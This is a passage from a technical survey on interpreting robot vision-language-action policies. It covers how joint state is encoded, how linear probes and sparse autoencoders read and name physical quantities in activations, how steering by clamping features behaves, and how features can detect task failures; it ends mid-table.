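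The tests have two weaknesses as a measure of how much a policy needs its state. The policy never saw a vector of zeros in training, so it may be reacting partly to the unfamiliar input and not to the missing information. The tests are also open loop, and *Let It Be Simple* (2026) shows how misleading that can be. On LIBERO, a small policy without state matched recorded hand movements about as accurately as the full policy, with 0.93 to 1.03 times its error. When it controlled the robot, it succeeded on only 44.0% of attempts in one suite, 18.2% in another and 2.0% in the suite of long tasks. It matched the recordings well because LIBERO's scenes are so regular that the images largely reveal the arm's position. The images were evidently not enough once the policy's own errors moved the arm off the recorded paths.

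### Why other studies rank the designs differently

On the table-clearing task where special tokens did worse, Driess and colleagues got good results from both text and continuous state in the backbone. They also trained π0 with each encoding, and it did worse than their own method both times. Their training method therefore mattered more than the choice between the two encodings. Each policy had only ten episodes per task, too few to detect a small difference between text and continuous state.

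Wang and colleagues found that projecting continuous state into the backbone clearly lowered performance. They measured the average number of tasks, out of five, that a policy completes in a row on CALVIN. The average was 4.44 both without state and with a projected state in the action head. It fell to 4.15 with the state projected into the backbone and rose to 4.48 with vocabulary aliases. The drop is about ten times the spread of 0.03 that they report for their baseline, so it is unlikely to be luck. The gain from aliases is much less certain, because a second table in the same paper gives the score with aliases as 4.45, almost the same as with no state.

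They attribute the drop to a mismatch between the projected vector and the vectors the backbone learned to process in pretraining. Such a mismatch can't be a general obstacle, because the same arrangement helped in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues and in *VLANeXt Family* by Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026). Wu, Liao and colleagues trained a policy on ordinary LIBERO scenes and tested it on LIBERO-plus, a version with altered cameras, lighting, objects and starting positions. On the LIBERO-plus Spatial suite, success rose from 80.5% without state to 87.7% with a projected state in the backbone.

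Most of that gain came from tests that moved the camera, where adding state raised success from 64.9% to 87.2%, presumably because the state still gave the arm's true position when the camera view was unfamiliar. With reworded instructions, adding state lowered success from 91.8% to 86.2%. On ordinary LIBERO, the policy scored 97.6% without state and 98.0% with it, so a test in familiar conditions would have shown almost no effect. Such a test can also hide harm. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that a real robot running π0 did equally well with and without state at its usual table height, but failed every time with state when they changed the height.

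The best place to feed in the state may depend on how the action expert uses the backbone's vectors. *SmolVLA* (2025) tested this on LIBERO with a frozen backbone. In the paper's table, feeding the state to the backbone worked better when the action tokens accessed those vectors through cross-attention, but feeding it to the action expert worked much better with self-attention. The paper's text contradicts the table by stating that the backbone was better in both cases.

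| Study | Test | No state | Projected state in the backbone | State on the action side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 45 short tasks | 54.6% | 56.8% | 55.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 20 composite tasks | 28.4% | 34.4% | 28.2% |
| Wu and colleagues | LIBERO-plus, Spatial | 80.5% | 87.7% | 83.4% (past actions) |
| Wang and colleagues | CALVIN, tasks in a row | 4.44 | 4.15 | 4.44 |
| *SmolVLA*, cross-attention | LIBERO | not given | 80.3% | 73.3% |
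| *SmolVLA*, self-attention | LIBERO | not given | 53.3% | 74.8% |

The table's comparison is not exact, because Wu and colleagues gave the action side past actions instead of the state. Their result shows that feeding the state into the backbone helps, but it can't show that the action side is a worse place for it.

The amount of training may explain part of the disagreement. A new projection has to learn from robot data alone, and Wang and colleagues trained on 400,000 examples (50,000 steps of 8), while Wu and colleagues used about 2.6 million. The training signal also differs. Driess and colleagues train the backbone itself to predict actions, which directly teaches it what the state means, whereas Wang and colleagues' backbone learns only through the action head. The training signal can't be the whole explanation, because Wu and colleagues' backbone had no action-prediction task of its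 own either. When Wang and colleagues moved the state into the backbone, they also changed how it conditions the action head, so their comparison varies two things at once. No study has varied these factors one at a time.

Some developers avoid the choice by using several encodings together. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, describe a policy based on π0.5 for a contest in simulated housework. Its backbone receives one projected token for the whole state and a further token for each of the 21 readings. The token for reading j is

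E[b] + e_j + Wφ(x_j).

E[b] is the vector for the reading's bin. The learned vector e_j marks which joint the reading belongs to, which lets the policy distinguish a shoulder reading from a wrist reading in the same bin. The last term projects sine and cosine values of the exact reading, which restores the detail lost to rounding and also covers readings outside the normal range. Both additions start at zero, so the policy initially behaves as it did without them. The team reports no test of this encoding against a simpler one.

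## How can a physical quantity be read out of a policy's activations?

Robot logs can help show what later layers do with a joint reading, which tracing where the reading enters the network does not reveal. An analyst can fit a regression that predicts a logged quantity from the policy's activations, then name the direction it finds after that quantity. Ruling out other names that would fit just as well is harder than fitting the regression.

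### Fitting and scoring a probe

The analyst runs the policy, or feeds it recorded observations, and saves its activations alongside time-stamped readings of the physical quantity. Each activation has to be paired with the reading from the same moment. If a gripper closes at 100 mm per second, a 50-millisecond mismatch makes every label recorded while it moves wrong by 5 mm.

One observation produces hundreds of activations in each layer, so the next choice is which of them to use. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) averages over all token positions, while *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* averages over chosen groups, such as the instruction tokens. Averaging over all positions is simple but can dilute a quantity that only a few image patches carry. Analysts usually fit a separate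 probe at each layer and report the best. Ideally, they pick the layer on one set of data and score it on another, because the best of, say, 36 noisy scores tends to be too high.

The probe is a linear map from each activation aᵢ to its reading yᵢ. An activation has thousands of coordinates, so an ordinary least-squares fit can match the training examples by accident. Ridge regression makes this less likely by penalising large weights. It chooses W and b to minimise

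Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − Waᵢ − b‖² + λ‖W‖².

The first term is the squared prediction error. The constant λ sets how strongly large weights are penalized, and the analyst chooses it by comparing several values using only the training data.

The test data should consist of whole episodes that were not used to fit the probe. Frames a fraction of a second apart are almost identical, so splitting frames at random would put near-copies of the test frames in the training set. Holding out whole scenes is stricter, because a probe can also learn to predict a table's height from which kitchen it is in. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry* holds out whole simulated houses. Buurmeijer and colleagues hold out 10% of their data but do not say whether they keep each episode's frames together, so their scores may be somewhat too high.

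The usual score compares the probe's predictions ŷᵢ with always guessing the average reading ȳ:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)².

R² is 1 for a perfect probe, 0 for one that always guesses the average, and negative for one that does worse. Because R² depends on how much the quantity varies, it should be reported with an error in physical units. In MolmoBot, for example, a probe for distances under 15 cm is off by about 1.3 cm, and a probe for distances of 15 to 70 cm by about 3.6 cm. The short-range probe has the smaller error but the lower R² (about 0.7 against 0.84), because distances vary less within its range.

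Finally, the analyst shuffles the labels and fits the probe again. If the probe still scores well, it is memorising examples. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) developed this kind of check for language models by giving each word a random label. The gap between the real score and the control score is the probe's selectivity. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports that linear probes tend to be more selective than more flexible ones, which is a good reason to start with a linear map.

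### A toy example with two correct labels

Suppose a gripper closes over five steps while an analyst records a single coordinate of the policy's activations.

| Step | Activation | Gripper opening | Opening predicted by the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 mm | 81.0 mm |
| 1 | 1 | 62 mm | 60.7 mm |
| 2 | 2 | 41 mm | 40.4 mm |
| 3 | 3 | 19 mm | 20.1 mm |
| 4 | 4 | 0 mm | −0.2 mm |

Without a ridge penalty, the best-fit line has a slope of −20.3 mm per unit of activation and an intercept of 81.0 mm. Its R² is about 0.999 and its average error is 0.84 mm. An analyst could reasonably label the coordinate "gripper opening".

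But the activation also equals the step number exactly, so "elapsed time" fits at least as well. Shuffling the labels does not distinguish the two. A line fitted to the five openings in random order has an average R² of 0.25, so the gripper label passes the test easily, and "elapsed time" passes too because shuffling destroys both relationships.

More recordings of the same smooth closing motion would also not show which quantity the coordinate tracks. The analyst needs an episode in which one quantity changes while the other does not, such as one where the robot waits three steps with its gripper open. During the wait, the coordinate will stay at 0 if it tracks the gripper and climb to 3 if it tracks time.

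A policy like π0.5 receives only the current observation, which doesn't include a clock. Any direction in its activations that tracks time must therefore depend on something in the images or readings that usually changes during an episode, such as the hand moving lower. In practice, a direction labelled "elapsed time" could be tracking any of several such changes, each of which would give it a different label.

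### Separating a quantity from whatever moves with it

One remedy is to shuffle the labels in a way that preserves their timing. *Refit the Probe* (2026), a study of sequence models, swaps whole label trajectories between sequences, so each control label still has a typical value for its position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels only among language-model states at the same position. On a robot, the equivalent is to swap gripper openings between episodes at the same step number. A probe that had learned only the typical opening at each step would score as well on the swapped labels as on the real ones.

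Another remedy is to subtract the part of the quantity that the rival predicts and probe for the remainder. *Present but Not Remembered* (Liao and Cao, 2026) uses this method to study what policies retain from the previous camera frame. In Octo-Small, which receives two frames at a time, a ridge probe recovered the earlier frame's content with an R² of 0.39, but the R² was about 0.02 for the part that the current frame could not predict. In the toy example, subtracting the openings predicted by the step number leaves remainders of −1.0, 1.3, 0.6, −1.1 and 0.2 mm, and the activation predicts none of this variation.

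Both remedies need recordings in which the schedule varies, and if the gripper closes at the same rate in every episode, there is no such variation to test. In simulation, an analyst can instead set the two quantities independently. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) did this with a drawer and a faucet in *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts*. They fitted ridge probes to ordinary recordings, then tested them on scenes that combined six object positions with four arm poses. With the arm held still, they also divided the change in the prediction by the true change in the object's position. This ratio, called the response, is 1 for a faithful probe.

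| Object | Model | Error on ordinary recordings | Error on combined scenes | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | SmolVLA | 5.6 mm | 74 mm | 0.18 |
| Drawer | OpenVLA | 3.9 mm | 76 mm | 0.15 |
| Faucet | SmolVLA | 0.076 rad | 0.67 rad | 0.02 |
| Faucet | OpenVLA | 0.057 rad | 0.65 rad | 0.05 |

When the drawer moved 100 mm and the arm stayed still, the SmolVLA probe's estimate changed by only 18 mm on average. In ordinary recordings the arm pulls the drawer, so a probe can estimate the drawer's position accurately from the arm's. An analyst who saw only the probe's 5.6 mm error would have labelled the direction "drawer position" with some confidence.

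The activations did contain the drawer's position, at least partly, but the first probes had relied on other cues. When Kim and colleagues replaced 36 training examples with 36 from combined scenes, the probes did better on those scenes and worse on ordinary recordings. Some of the error may also come from unfamiliar images, since policies rarely see a drawer open with the hand elsewhere. The pattern does not hold for every object, since the probe for a mug that could move freely was already off by 128 mm on ordinary recordings.

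Some probes target time. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) labelled each moment with the fraction of the episode remaining, 1 − t/T, and predicted it from π0.5's activations with an R² of 0.95. The prediction barely changed when they swapped the object named in the instruction, so it hardly depended on which task the robot was given. They acknowledge that the label mixes elapsed time with real progress.

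A follow-up by the same group, *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026), flags a failure when the probe's reading falls too far behind the usual schedule. In simulation, a failed attempt got a higher alarm score than a successful one about 91% of the time. The probe must respond to the scene to some extent, because a probe that only reproduced the usual schedule could not fall behind it. The 91% figure may overstate this response, because failed attempts tend to run longer and the alarm score rises with time whenever the reading stalls.

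### Reading back an input and recovering an inferred quantity

A high R² means different things depending on whether the network received the quantity as input or had to compute it. A linear probe can recover all 16 joint readings almost perfectly from a projected state token, even if the projection matrix is still random. Later layers add to this vector instead of replacing it, so much of the original signal can survive many layers. For an input quantity, a high score therefore shows that the network has not lost the information, but an untrained network could also score high.

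Recovering a quantity from the activations is stronger evidence when that quantity is not one of the inputs. If a network receives only pixels and a linear probe recovers the hand's position in metres, some part of the network must have converted the image into a form from which the position is easy to extract.

*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry* allows this comparison within a single policy, MolmoBot, because only its action expert receives the joint angles. The position experiment used 945 simulated scenes. In each, the simulator moved the arm instantly to ten poses and combined them with five positions of the target object. These jumps broke the usual link between the hand's position and elapsed time. The hand's horizontal position also barely predicted the object's, with an R² of at most 0.02.

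| Quantity | Network | Relevant input | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand position | backbone | images only | 0.92 |
| Hand position | action expert | joint angles | 0.998 |
| Target position | backbone | images only | 0.75 |
| Hand orientation | backbone | images only | 0.31 |
| Hand orientation | action expert | joint angles | 0.87 |

The action expert's 0.998, an error of about 1.1 cm, is the highest score in the table, but the backbone's 0.92 is better evidence of what a network has learned to compute. The action expert's score largely reflects the joint angles it receives as input, although finding the hand's position from them takes some trigonometry. A regression from the raw joint angles would show how much of that calculation the expert does. If the regression also scored close to 0.998, the expert would have added little.

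Table height differs between houses, so a probe can predict part of the target object's position from the house alone. Correcting for this by subtracting each scene's average position lowered the target's R² from 0.75 to 0.57 but left the hand's at 0.92.

The target's position becomes readable only in later layers, which is also evidence that the backbone computes it, since an echoed input would normally be readable from the start. Within a scene, a probe on the instruction tokens can't recover the position at all before layer 12, and does best at layers 18 to 21. The position becomes readable in the action expert only from layer 18, and the expert can get it only from the backbone. Early readability doesn't show that a quantity is an input, though. The hand's position is not an input, but it is readable from the backbone's first layer, by which point the vision encoder has already processed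 the images.

Robot training may contribute little to how well a probe can recover an inferred quantity. In *Progress Probes P²*, a probe recovered task progress from π0.5 with an R² of 0.83, but it also reached 0.69 on the PaliGemma backbone before any robot training. Only the difference between these scores can count as evidence of what robot training added.

It also helps to run the regression on the raw inputs for comparison. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) does this for networks that predict how a simulated scene will develop. A ridge regression on the raw inputs recovered almost nothing about an object's mass (R² of 0.03), while a ridge probe on one network's internal state reached 0.51. The scores come from different sets of moments, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the network had combined its inputs into an estimate of the mass.

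Buurmeijer and colleagues used linear probes, which they call observers, to predict the position and orientation of the robot's hand from the activations of four VLAs. They tested π0, π0.5 and π0-FAST (a version of π0 that generates actions as tokens) on LIBERO and DROID, and OpenVLA on another set of real recordings. Across models and datasets, R² ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 for position and from 0.53 to 0.99 for orientation.

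Some of these scores may reflect information the policy was given rather than information it inferred. OpenVLA received one image and no state, so its probes measure what it could infer, and the same is true of π0's backbone. Probes on π0.5 may partly recover state values written as numerals in its prompt. If the tested versions kept the state in the prompt, this could explain why π0.5 had the highest average R² on both LIBERO and DROID. The ranking therefore can't show that π0.5 understands the scene better.

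Buurmeijer and colleagues' probes predicted upcoming actions less well than current states. The gap was wider on DROID's real recordings than on LIBERO, with scores about a third lower for actions but nearly the same for states. They suggest that policies trained on LIBERO's regular demonstrations may learn a more rigid link from state to action. They also note that real action labels are noisier, which would lower R² even if the activations were just as orderly.

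### The shape a quantity takes

A probe can show that a quantity is readable, but not how the activations move as the quantity changes. Suppose an activation consists of the three numbers t, cos t and sin t. A probe can read t perfectly from the first number, but the activation follows a spiral, not a straight line, as t increases. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry* maps such paths by changing one quantity at a time.

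Hand position has the simplest representation. It can be read from three directions in MolmoBot's backbone, and adding more does not help. When the hand moves in a straight line through the room, the activation moves in a nearly straight line within the space those directions span. In the action expert, the activations for different hand positions are arranged like the positions in the room, but the arrangement is stretched.

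Two directions in the backbone encode the distance from the gripper to the target, one accurate between 15 and 70 cm and the other below 15 cm. To test whether they are separate, the researchers repeatedly fitted a probe for the longer distances and deleted the direction it found. After 32 deletions, the R² for longer distances had fallen from 0.84 to almost zero, but the R² for short distances was still 0.71. Deleting the short-range directions produced the reverse pattern.

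The short-range and long-range probe directions are also nearly at right angles, with a cosine of 0.04, but this is weaker evidence than the deletion test that the two directions differ. Each fit includes a lot of noise, so even two copies of the same probe, fitted on different halves of the data, have a cosine of only about 0.23. On artificial activations with a single distance direction, the short-range and long-range probes had a cosine of 0.95, so the method does not create right angles by itself. However, the artificial data were evidently much easier to fit than the real activations.

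A single linear probe fits the hand's distance to the target worse over the whole range than two probes, one for far and one for near. The proposed explanation is that a policy needs only a rough distance while the hand approaches but about a centimetre of accuracy when it grasps, and one direction in activation space may not serve both needs. The spatial direction from the hand to the target has no such difference in scale and needs only one probe. The distance encoding can also be described as a single curve in activation space, which two linear probes would also fit better than one because it runs along one direction while the hand is far away and turns into another as it gets close.

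An input's format can affect the shape its values trace in the activations. MolmoBot's wrist joint can turn only from −172.8° to +172.8°, and over that range the action expert's activations trace an open arc, not the circle an analyst might expect because rotation is cyclic. The two ends of the arc lie far apart, even though the wrist positions they represent are only about 14° apart.

To find the cause, the experimenters drove the simulated joint past its limit through a full turn, so that the final images were identical to the first and only the joint reading differed. The backbone's activation returned exactly to its starting point, but the action expert's did not. The action expert therefore represents the raw joint number, not just the visible orientation of the hand. The joint limit helps to explain why training left the arc open, since the policy never saw two joint readings 360° apart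 that meant the same thing. The raw angle is therefore the better target to fit in the action expert. For a quantity that does wrap round, the sine and cosine are better because they do not jump from +180° to −180°.

The paper repeats some of these tests on DROID's real recordings with MolmoBot, π0.5 and another VLA, MolmoAct2. Hand position could be read out of all three with an R² of 0.78 to 0.92, and wrist orientation with an R² of 0.52 to 0.69. Both distance directions also reappeared, more clearly in π0.5 and MolmoAct2 than in MolmoBot, which was trained in simulation.

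This replication is only partial. DROID does not record where objects are, so the distance label is the hand's distance from where it later closes. That distance usually shrinks as the grasp approaches, so time remaining is again an alternative label, and nobody can move the objects in a recording to separate the two. The evidence for the wrist arc is weaker still, because it comes from one extra episode in which an operator turned the wrist between −79° and +84°. That is less than half a turn, so the open arc could be part of a circle. In π0.5's action expert, the arc appeared only when the analysts fixed the random noise and looked at an intermediate step of action generation.

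### Predicting what an action will do

All of these probes read a current quantity or estimate progress through an episode, but a policy also has to choose between actions with different consequences. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked whether a probe could predict where an object would be after a particular action chunk. They used OpenVLA-OFT on a LIBERO task in which a robot puts two mugs on two plates. At 404 moments, they simulated 32 different chunks and recorded where the mugs ended up.

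Their probe combines a compressed activation z with a summary S(u) of the candidate chunk u:

predicted value = w·z + zᵀM S(u).

The first part is an ordinary probe that ignores the action. The second predicts the change that the action will cause. S(u) contains the total of each kind of movement in the chunk and terms for their order. Multiplying S(u) by z lets the effect of an action depend on the situation. For example, raising the hand by 5 cm lifts a mug only if the gripper is holding it. A probe that added separate terms for z and S(u) could not express this.

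| Position after the chunk | Ordinary probe, R² | With the action term, R² |
|---|---|---|
| White mug, height | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| White mug, x | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| White mug, y | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Yellow-and-white mug, height | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Yellow-and-white mug, x | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Yellow-and-white mug, y | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The ordinary probe predicts the white mug's current height with an R² of 0.96, but this falls to 0.64 for its height after the action chunk. Adding the action term recovers almost all of that drop. Predictions of horizontal position improve less, largely because the probe is less accurate on the mugs' current horizontal positions. For example, its R² is only 0.58 for the yellow-and-white mug's current x position.

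Some of this accuracy comes from the action, which the probe also receives. A fairer measure is how much the multiplied version gains over one that adds the activation and the action. For the change in a mug's position, the added version scored 0.80 to 0.95 and the multiplied version 0.90 to 0.98. The gain is modest but appears for all six coordinates, which suggests that the activations carry information about what an action would do in the current situation. So far, this result comes from a single task.

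## How are discovered features named without a concept vocabulary?

A probe can only test for a quantity that an analyst has already chosen. Other methods find directions in the activations first and leave analysts to name them afterwards, so they could reveal quantities that nobody thought to look for. Analysts name features in language models from words, and for robot policies they have also tried using video, task descriptions, turning points in the arm's motion and logged facts. Logged facts give the most testable names, but even a name that passes its tests can be misleading about how the feature affects the robot.

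### Naming directions by the words they promote

Häon and colleagues borrowed the vocabulary method from language models. It applies to the fixed vectors v that each layer's feed-forward block adds up:

output = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + fₘ(x)vₘ.

The activation x determines only the weights f, not the vectors v. Scoring each v against the vocabulary therefore requires the trained policy but no recordings, which is why Häon and colleagues preferred this method to an SAE.

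Many vectors seem to keep the meanings they had before robot training. In a sample of ten vectors per layer, recognisable patterns were about as common in π0-FAST as in PaliGemma, the network it was built on. In π0-FAST, one vector in layer 15 promotes "tough", "strength" and "strong", and one in layer 18 promotes first names such as "javier" and "jorge". First names are unlikely to help control a robot arm, so a vector can probably keep its meaning without being useful to the policy.

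Some vectors affect motion in the way their labels suggest. When Häon and colleagues gave a group of "fast" vectors a high weight in OpenVLA, the hand moved 27.7% further on average than with a group of "slow" ones. On a real arm running π0-FAST, "low" vectors produced the lowest carrying paths and "slow" vectors the slowest movements, but "high" and "fast" vectors made little difference.

The method fails when no word describes a direction. For one vector in layer 1 of the policy, the top ten entries are all action tokens, the codes that π0-FAST uses to write movements. The first three are 701, 689 and 706, and a reader can't tell from them where the arm will go. A direction for the elbow angle or the wrist force would probably be just as hard to name this way, even if it tracked the reading precisely.

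The method can also fail when a word for the concept exists. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a real robot running π0.5, with a cluster of red chips and a cluster of yellow chips on the table. When the instruction mentioned no colour, strengthening vectors that promote "red" or "yellow" did not consistently send the arm to the matching cluster over ten attempts per condition, and the results overlapped with those for random vectors. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better. Colour should have been an easy case for a method based on words, though this was a small test of one fine-tuned policy.

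### Fitting a sparse autoencoder to a policy

To fit an SAE, an analyst first runs the policy or feeds it recorded demonstrations and saves the activations at one layer. Instead of using a sparsity penalty, many SAEs keep only the k strongest features and set the rest to zero. For layer 20 of OpenVLA, Ahmed and colleagues fitted 16,384 features to three to four million activations per task suite, with about 50 features active at a time.

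An SAE can have a low reconstruction error and still lose information the policy depends on. Jin and colleagues replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction while the policy controlled a simulated robot. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the SAE captured 99.9% of the variance in the activations, but the success rate fell from 68% to zero. π0.5 still succeeded at least 95% of the time at every layer they tested. Jin and colleagues suggest that OpenVLA is more fragile because it rounds each action value into one of 256 bins, so a small error can select the wrong bin. When an SAE loses information the policy depends on, names for its features can describe only part of the policy's computation.

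### Names from video, tasks and events

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, named features by eye. A person looked at a chart of the most active features over one episode, aligned with the camera frames, and picked out features whose peaks coincided with something visible. The person then checked the other episodes where each feature was strongest. In a random sample of 120 features from π0.5 and OpenVLA, 95 tracked an identifiable event or visual state.

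One π0.5 feature was active when the robot's hand was above an object it was about to grasp. When Swann and colleagues strengthened that feature in three simulated tasks, the robot hovered over the object without picking it up. They named another feature "transport" because it was active while the robot carried an object. Strengthening it made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the goal, which suggests that "moving to the goal" is a better name. They also report that many features with clean activation patterns had weak or unpredictable effects.

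Video alone leaves the meaning of some features unclear, and the robot's own readings could settle it. A third feature fires during pinch grasps of thin objects and about half as strongly during wider grasps. It could represent a type of grasp or just how far the gripper is open. Comparing the feature's strength with the logged gripper width, including moments when the gripper is nearly closed but holding nothing, would help to separate the two.

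Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, replaced the viewer with a score. For a concept such as an object or a type of motion, they compare a feature's average activation in tasks that involve the concept, m₁, with its average in tasks that do not, m₀:

score = (m₁ − m₀)/s × frequency.

Here s is the standard deviation, so the first factor is Cohen's d, a common measure of how far apart two groups are. The frequency is the share of samples in which the feature is among the k most active. For example, a hypothetical feature with d = 2.0 and a frequency of 10% would score 0.2. One with d = 0.8 and a frequency of 50% would score 0.4, so it would rank higher even though it separates the tasks less well.

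This method scales easily, and Grant and colleagues used it to match features to 79 concepts across more than 520 SAEs. But each label applies to a whole task, so a feature can get the label by responding to anything else that differs between the two groups of tasks. If every stove task takes place in the same simulated kitchen, a feature for the kitchen's wallpaper could score as highly for "stove" as a feature for the stove.

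Jin and colleagues work at a finer scale, with moments in the arm's motion. Software reduces each path of the hand to the fewest waypoints that, when joined by straight lines, reproduce it to within a set error. It then groups waypoints from the same task by similarity in the images, the robot's state and the progress through the episode, and drops groups that appear in fewer than half of the episodes. Each feature is scored on whether it spikes, switches on or switches off within five steps on either side of a remaining waypoint. The score first subtracts the feature's average level in that window, so being constantly strong doesn't raise it.

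In OpenVLA, this score picked out features that affected task success. Switching off one of the top five lowered the success rate by 19.2 percentage points on average, against 4.2 points for features chosen by their average strength near the same events. Switching off randomly chosen features had almost no effect. A vision-language model wrote a short description of each event but did not name the features, and Jin and colleagues say that the meaning of individual features remains unclear. Suppressing a feature picked for an event in one task lowered success about as much in a different task (17.3 points against 17.8), so these features seem to contribute to movements that many tasks share.

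Jin and colleagues derive events only from the path of the hand, so their method can miss an object slipping in the gripper. They leave events based on contact and force to future work.

### Matching features against logged facts

In their method, MIND, Ahmed and colleagues write a list of concepts before looking at any feature, and software marks each concept as true or false at every step of every recording. State concepts describe the present, such as "bowl grasped", and decision concepts describe the coming action, such as "gripper closing next". A feature takes a concept's name only if the two agree often enough.

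The rule measures the agreement between a feature and a concept by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the feature's firings on which the concept is true, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the feature fires. A feature fires when its strength exceeds a threshold, and the rule tries thresholds of 0, 10, 20 and 30% of the feature's maximum. A name qualifies if it has a precision of at least 0.9, a recall of at least 0.05 and at least 50 firings. If several names qualify, the feature gets the one with the highest recall.

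In a hypothetical example, "gripper closing next" is true for 1,000 of the activations used for naming, and "gripper near bowl" is true for 2,000.

| Firing level | Firings | "Closing next" true | Precision, recall | "Near bowl" true | Precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 | 420 | 0.70, 0.42 | 510 | 0.85, 0.26 |
| 10% | 400 | 364 | 0.91, 0.36 | 372 | 0.93, 0.19 |
| 20% | 250 | 240 | 0.96, 0.24 | 245 | 0.98, 0.12 |
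| 30% | 120 | 118 | 0.98, 0.12 | 120 | 1.00, 0.06 |

Neither name is precise enough at the lowest level, but both are at the other three. "Closing next" at the 10% level is chosen because it has the highest recall, 0.36. "Near bowl" is slightly more precise at every level, but it covers twice as many moments as "closing next", and the feature misses most of them.

The name and its level are then tested, unchanged, on episodes that were not used to choose them. Suppose the feature fires 160 times in these episodes, 148 of them correctly, and the concept is true 500 times. Precision is 0.925 and recall is 0.30, so the name passes these floors. The firings must also come from at least five episodes, with no more than half from any one, so the name would fail if 90 of the 160 came from a single episode.

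This test guards against a name that fits only a few recordings. Like a probe, it still can't separate two facts that always occur together, such as the gripper closing and the gripper being near the bowl, without scenes where only one of them occurs.

The fixed precision floor also makes it too easy for features to match common facts. If the hand is open 95% of the time, a feature that fires at random will have a precision of about 0.95 for "hand open". Ahmed and colleagues found this in the action expert of a real robot's π0.5, where thousands of random directions were named after concepts that held at every action token. They count those concepts separately. The recall floor is lenient too, since a feature that fires on one in twenty grasps can be called "grasp" even if it only tracks grasps of one bowl.

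With the separate count, names from SAE features compare well with those from simpler alternatives. In four simulated tasks, SAE features of π0.5 gave names for 42 to 53 concepts per task that held in new object layouts, compared with 13 to 16 for single coordinates of the activation and 8 to 11 for random directions. On OpenVLA, where the test included a task absent from the SAE's training data, neither feed-forward neurons nor an SAE fitted to an untrained copy of the policy gave any names that held.

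### What happened when MIND's features were clamped

For decision concepts, Ahmed and colleagues clamped the named feature at 1.5 times its maximum while the policy controlled a simulated robot. OpenVLA mostly moved in the named direction. For 12 of 14 motion concepts, the share of steps in that direction rose from 0–0.25 to 0.92–1.00. In the 11 of these cases where distance applies, the hand was 5 to 22 cm from its normal path after 20 steps. Clamping other features equally strongly never raised the share by more than 0.08. For the other two concepts, both downward moves, the share rose from about 0.35 to 0.68 and 0.54.

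In π0.5, the features' names had the wrong sign. Clamping the feature named for movement along +x lowered the share of +x steps from 0.36 to 0.06, while clamping random features gave 0.48. To find out why, Ahmed and colleagues calculated the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the activation most increases movement along +x. They did the same for several other decisions, and all nine named features they tested pointed slightly against the gradient for their own decision. Four probes fitted with labels did too, so the SAE was not the cause.

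Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the name still identifies the quantity the policy acts through. The clamp result supports this for the axis of movement, but steering this robot by the name would send it the wrong way. The naming rule also excluded the features most closely aligned with the gradient. Most of them fired mainly when the arm was not about to move along +x, and their best label, −x, was too imprecise to count as a name. Clamping one of these features raised the share of +x steps to 1.00, but the robot then failed every task. MIND's rule selects features only by when they fire, which evidently does not determine what they cause.

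### Using the names to detect failures

MIND also monitors the named features during an attempt. It records whether each feature is active, how often it has been active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it has switched on or off. A logistic model turns these numbers into a score and raises an alarm when the score stays high for three frames. The figures below are the chance that a failed attempt scores higher than a successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

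| Policy and tasks | Full activation | Named features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Object | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.988 | 0.991 |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| π0.5, real robot, pot and lid | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| π0.5, real robot, stacking cups | 0.61 | 0.60 |

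Named features detect failures about as well as the full activation. On simulated π0.5, named features caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms on 3% of successful attempts, compared with 95% and 6% for the full activation. The typical alarm came 10 steps after things went wrong, compared with 158 steps for a rule that flagged unusually long attempts. The LingBot-VLA scores are low partly because the monitor received only the opening frames. The real-robot results are too uncertain to distinguish from guessing, since there were only 19 attempts at one task and 22 at the other, and the operator stopped failing attempts early.

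Good detection is weak evidence that the names are right, because the alarm depends on the features' activity and would work the same if the labels were swapped. The written explanations of failures are a better test, because a language model produces them from a record of which named features were active. The model correctly identified the type of 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, about as often as a simple fixed rule applied to the same record. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the list of concepts, which lacks the task stages that would distinguish one kind of failure from another.

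### Are most features tied to a few episodes?

Swann and colleagues divided features into general ones, which respond to the same kind of event in many episodes, and memorised ones, which are specific to one episode, scene or narrow version of a task. They hand-labelled 30 features per dataset and trained a classifier on four statistics: the share of episodes in which a feature appears, how often it switches on, how long it stays on and how strong it gets.

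| Policy and data | Features | General | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
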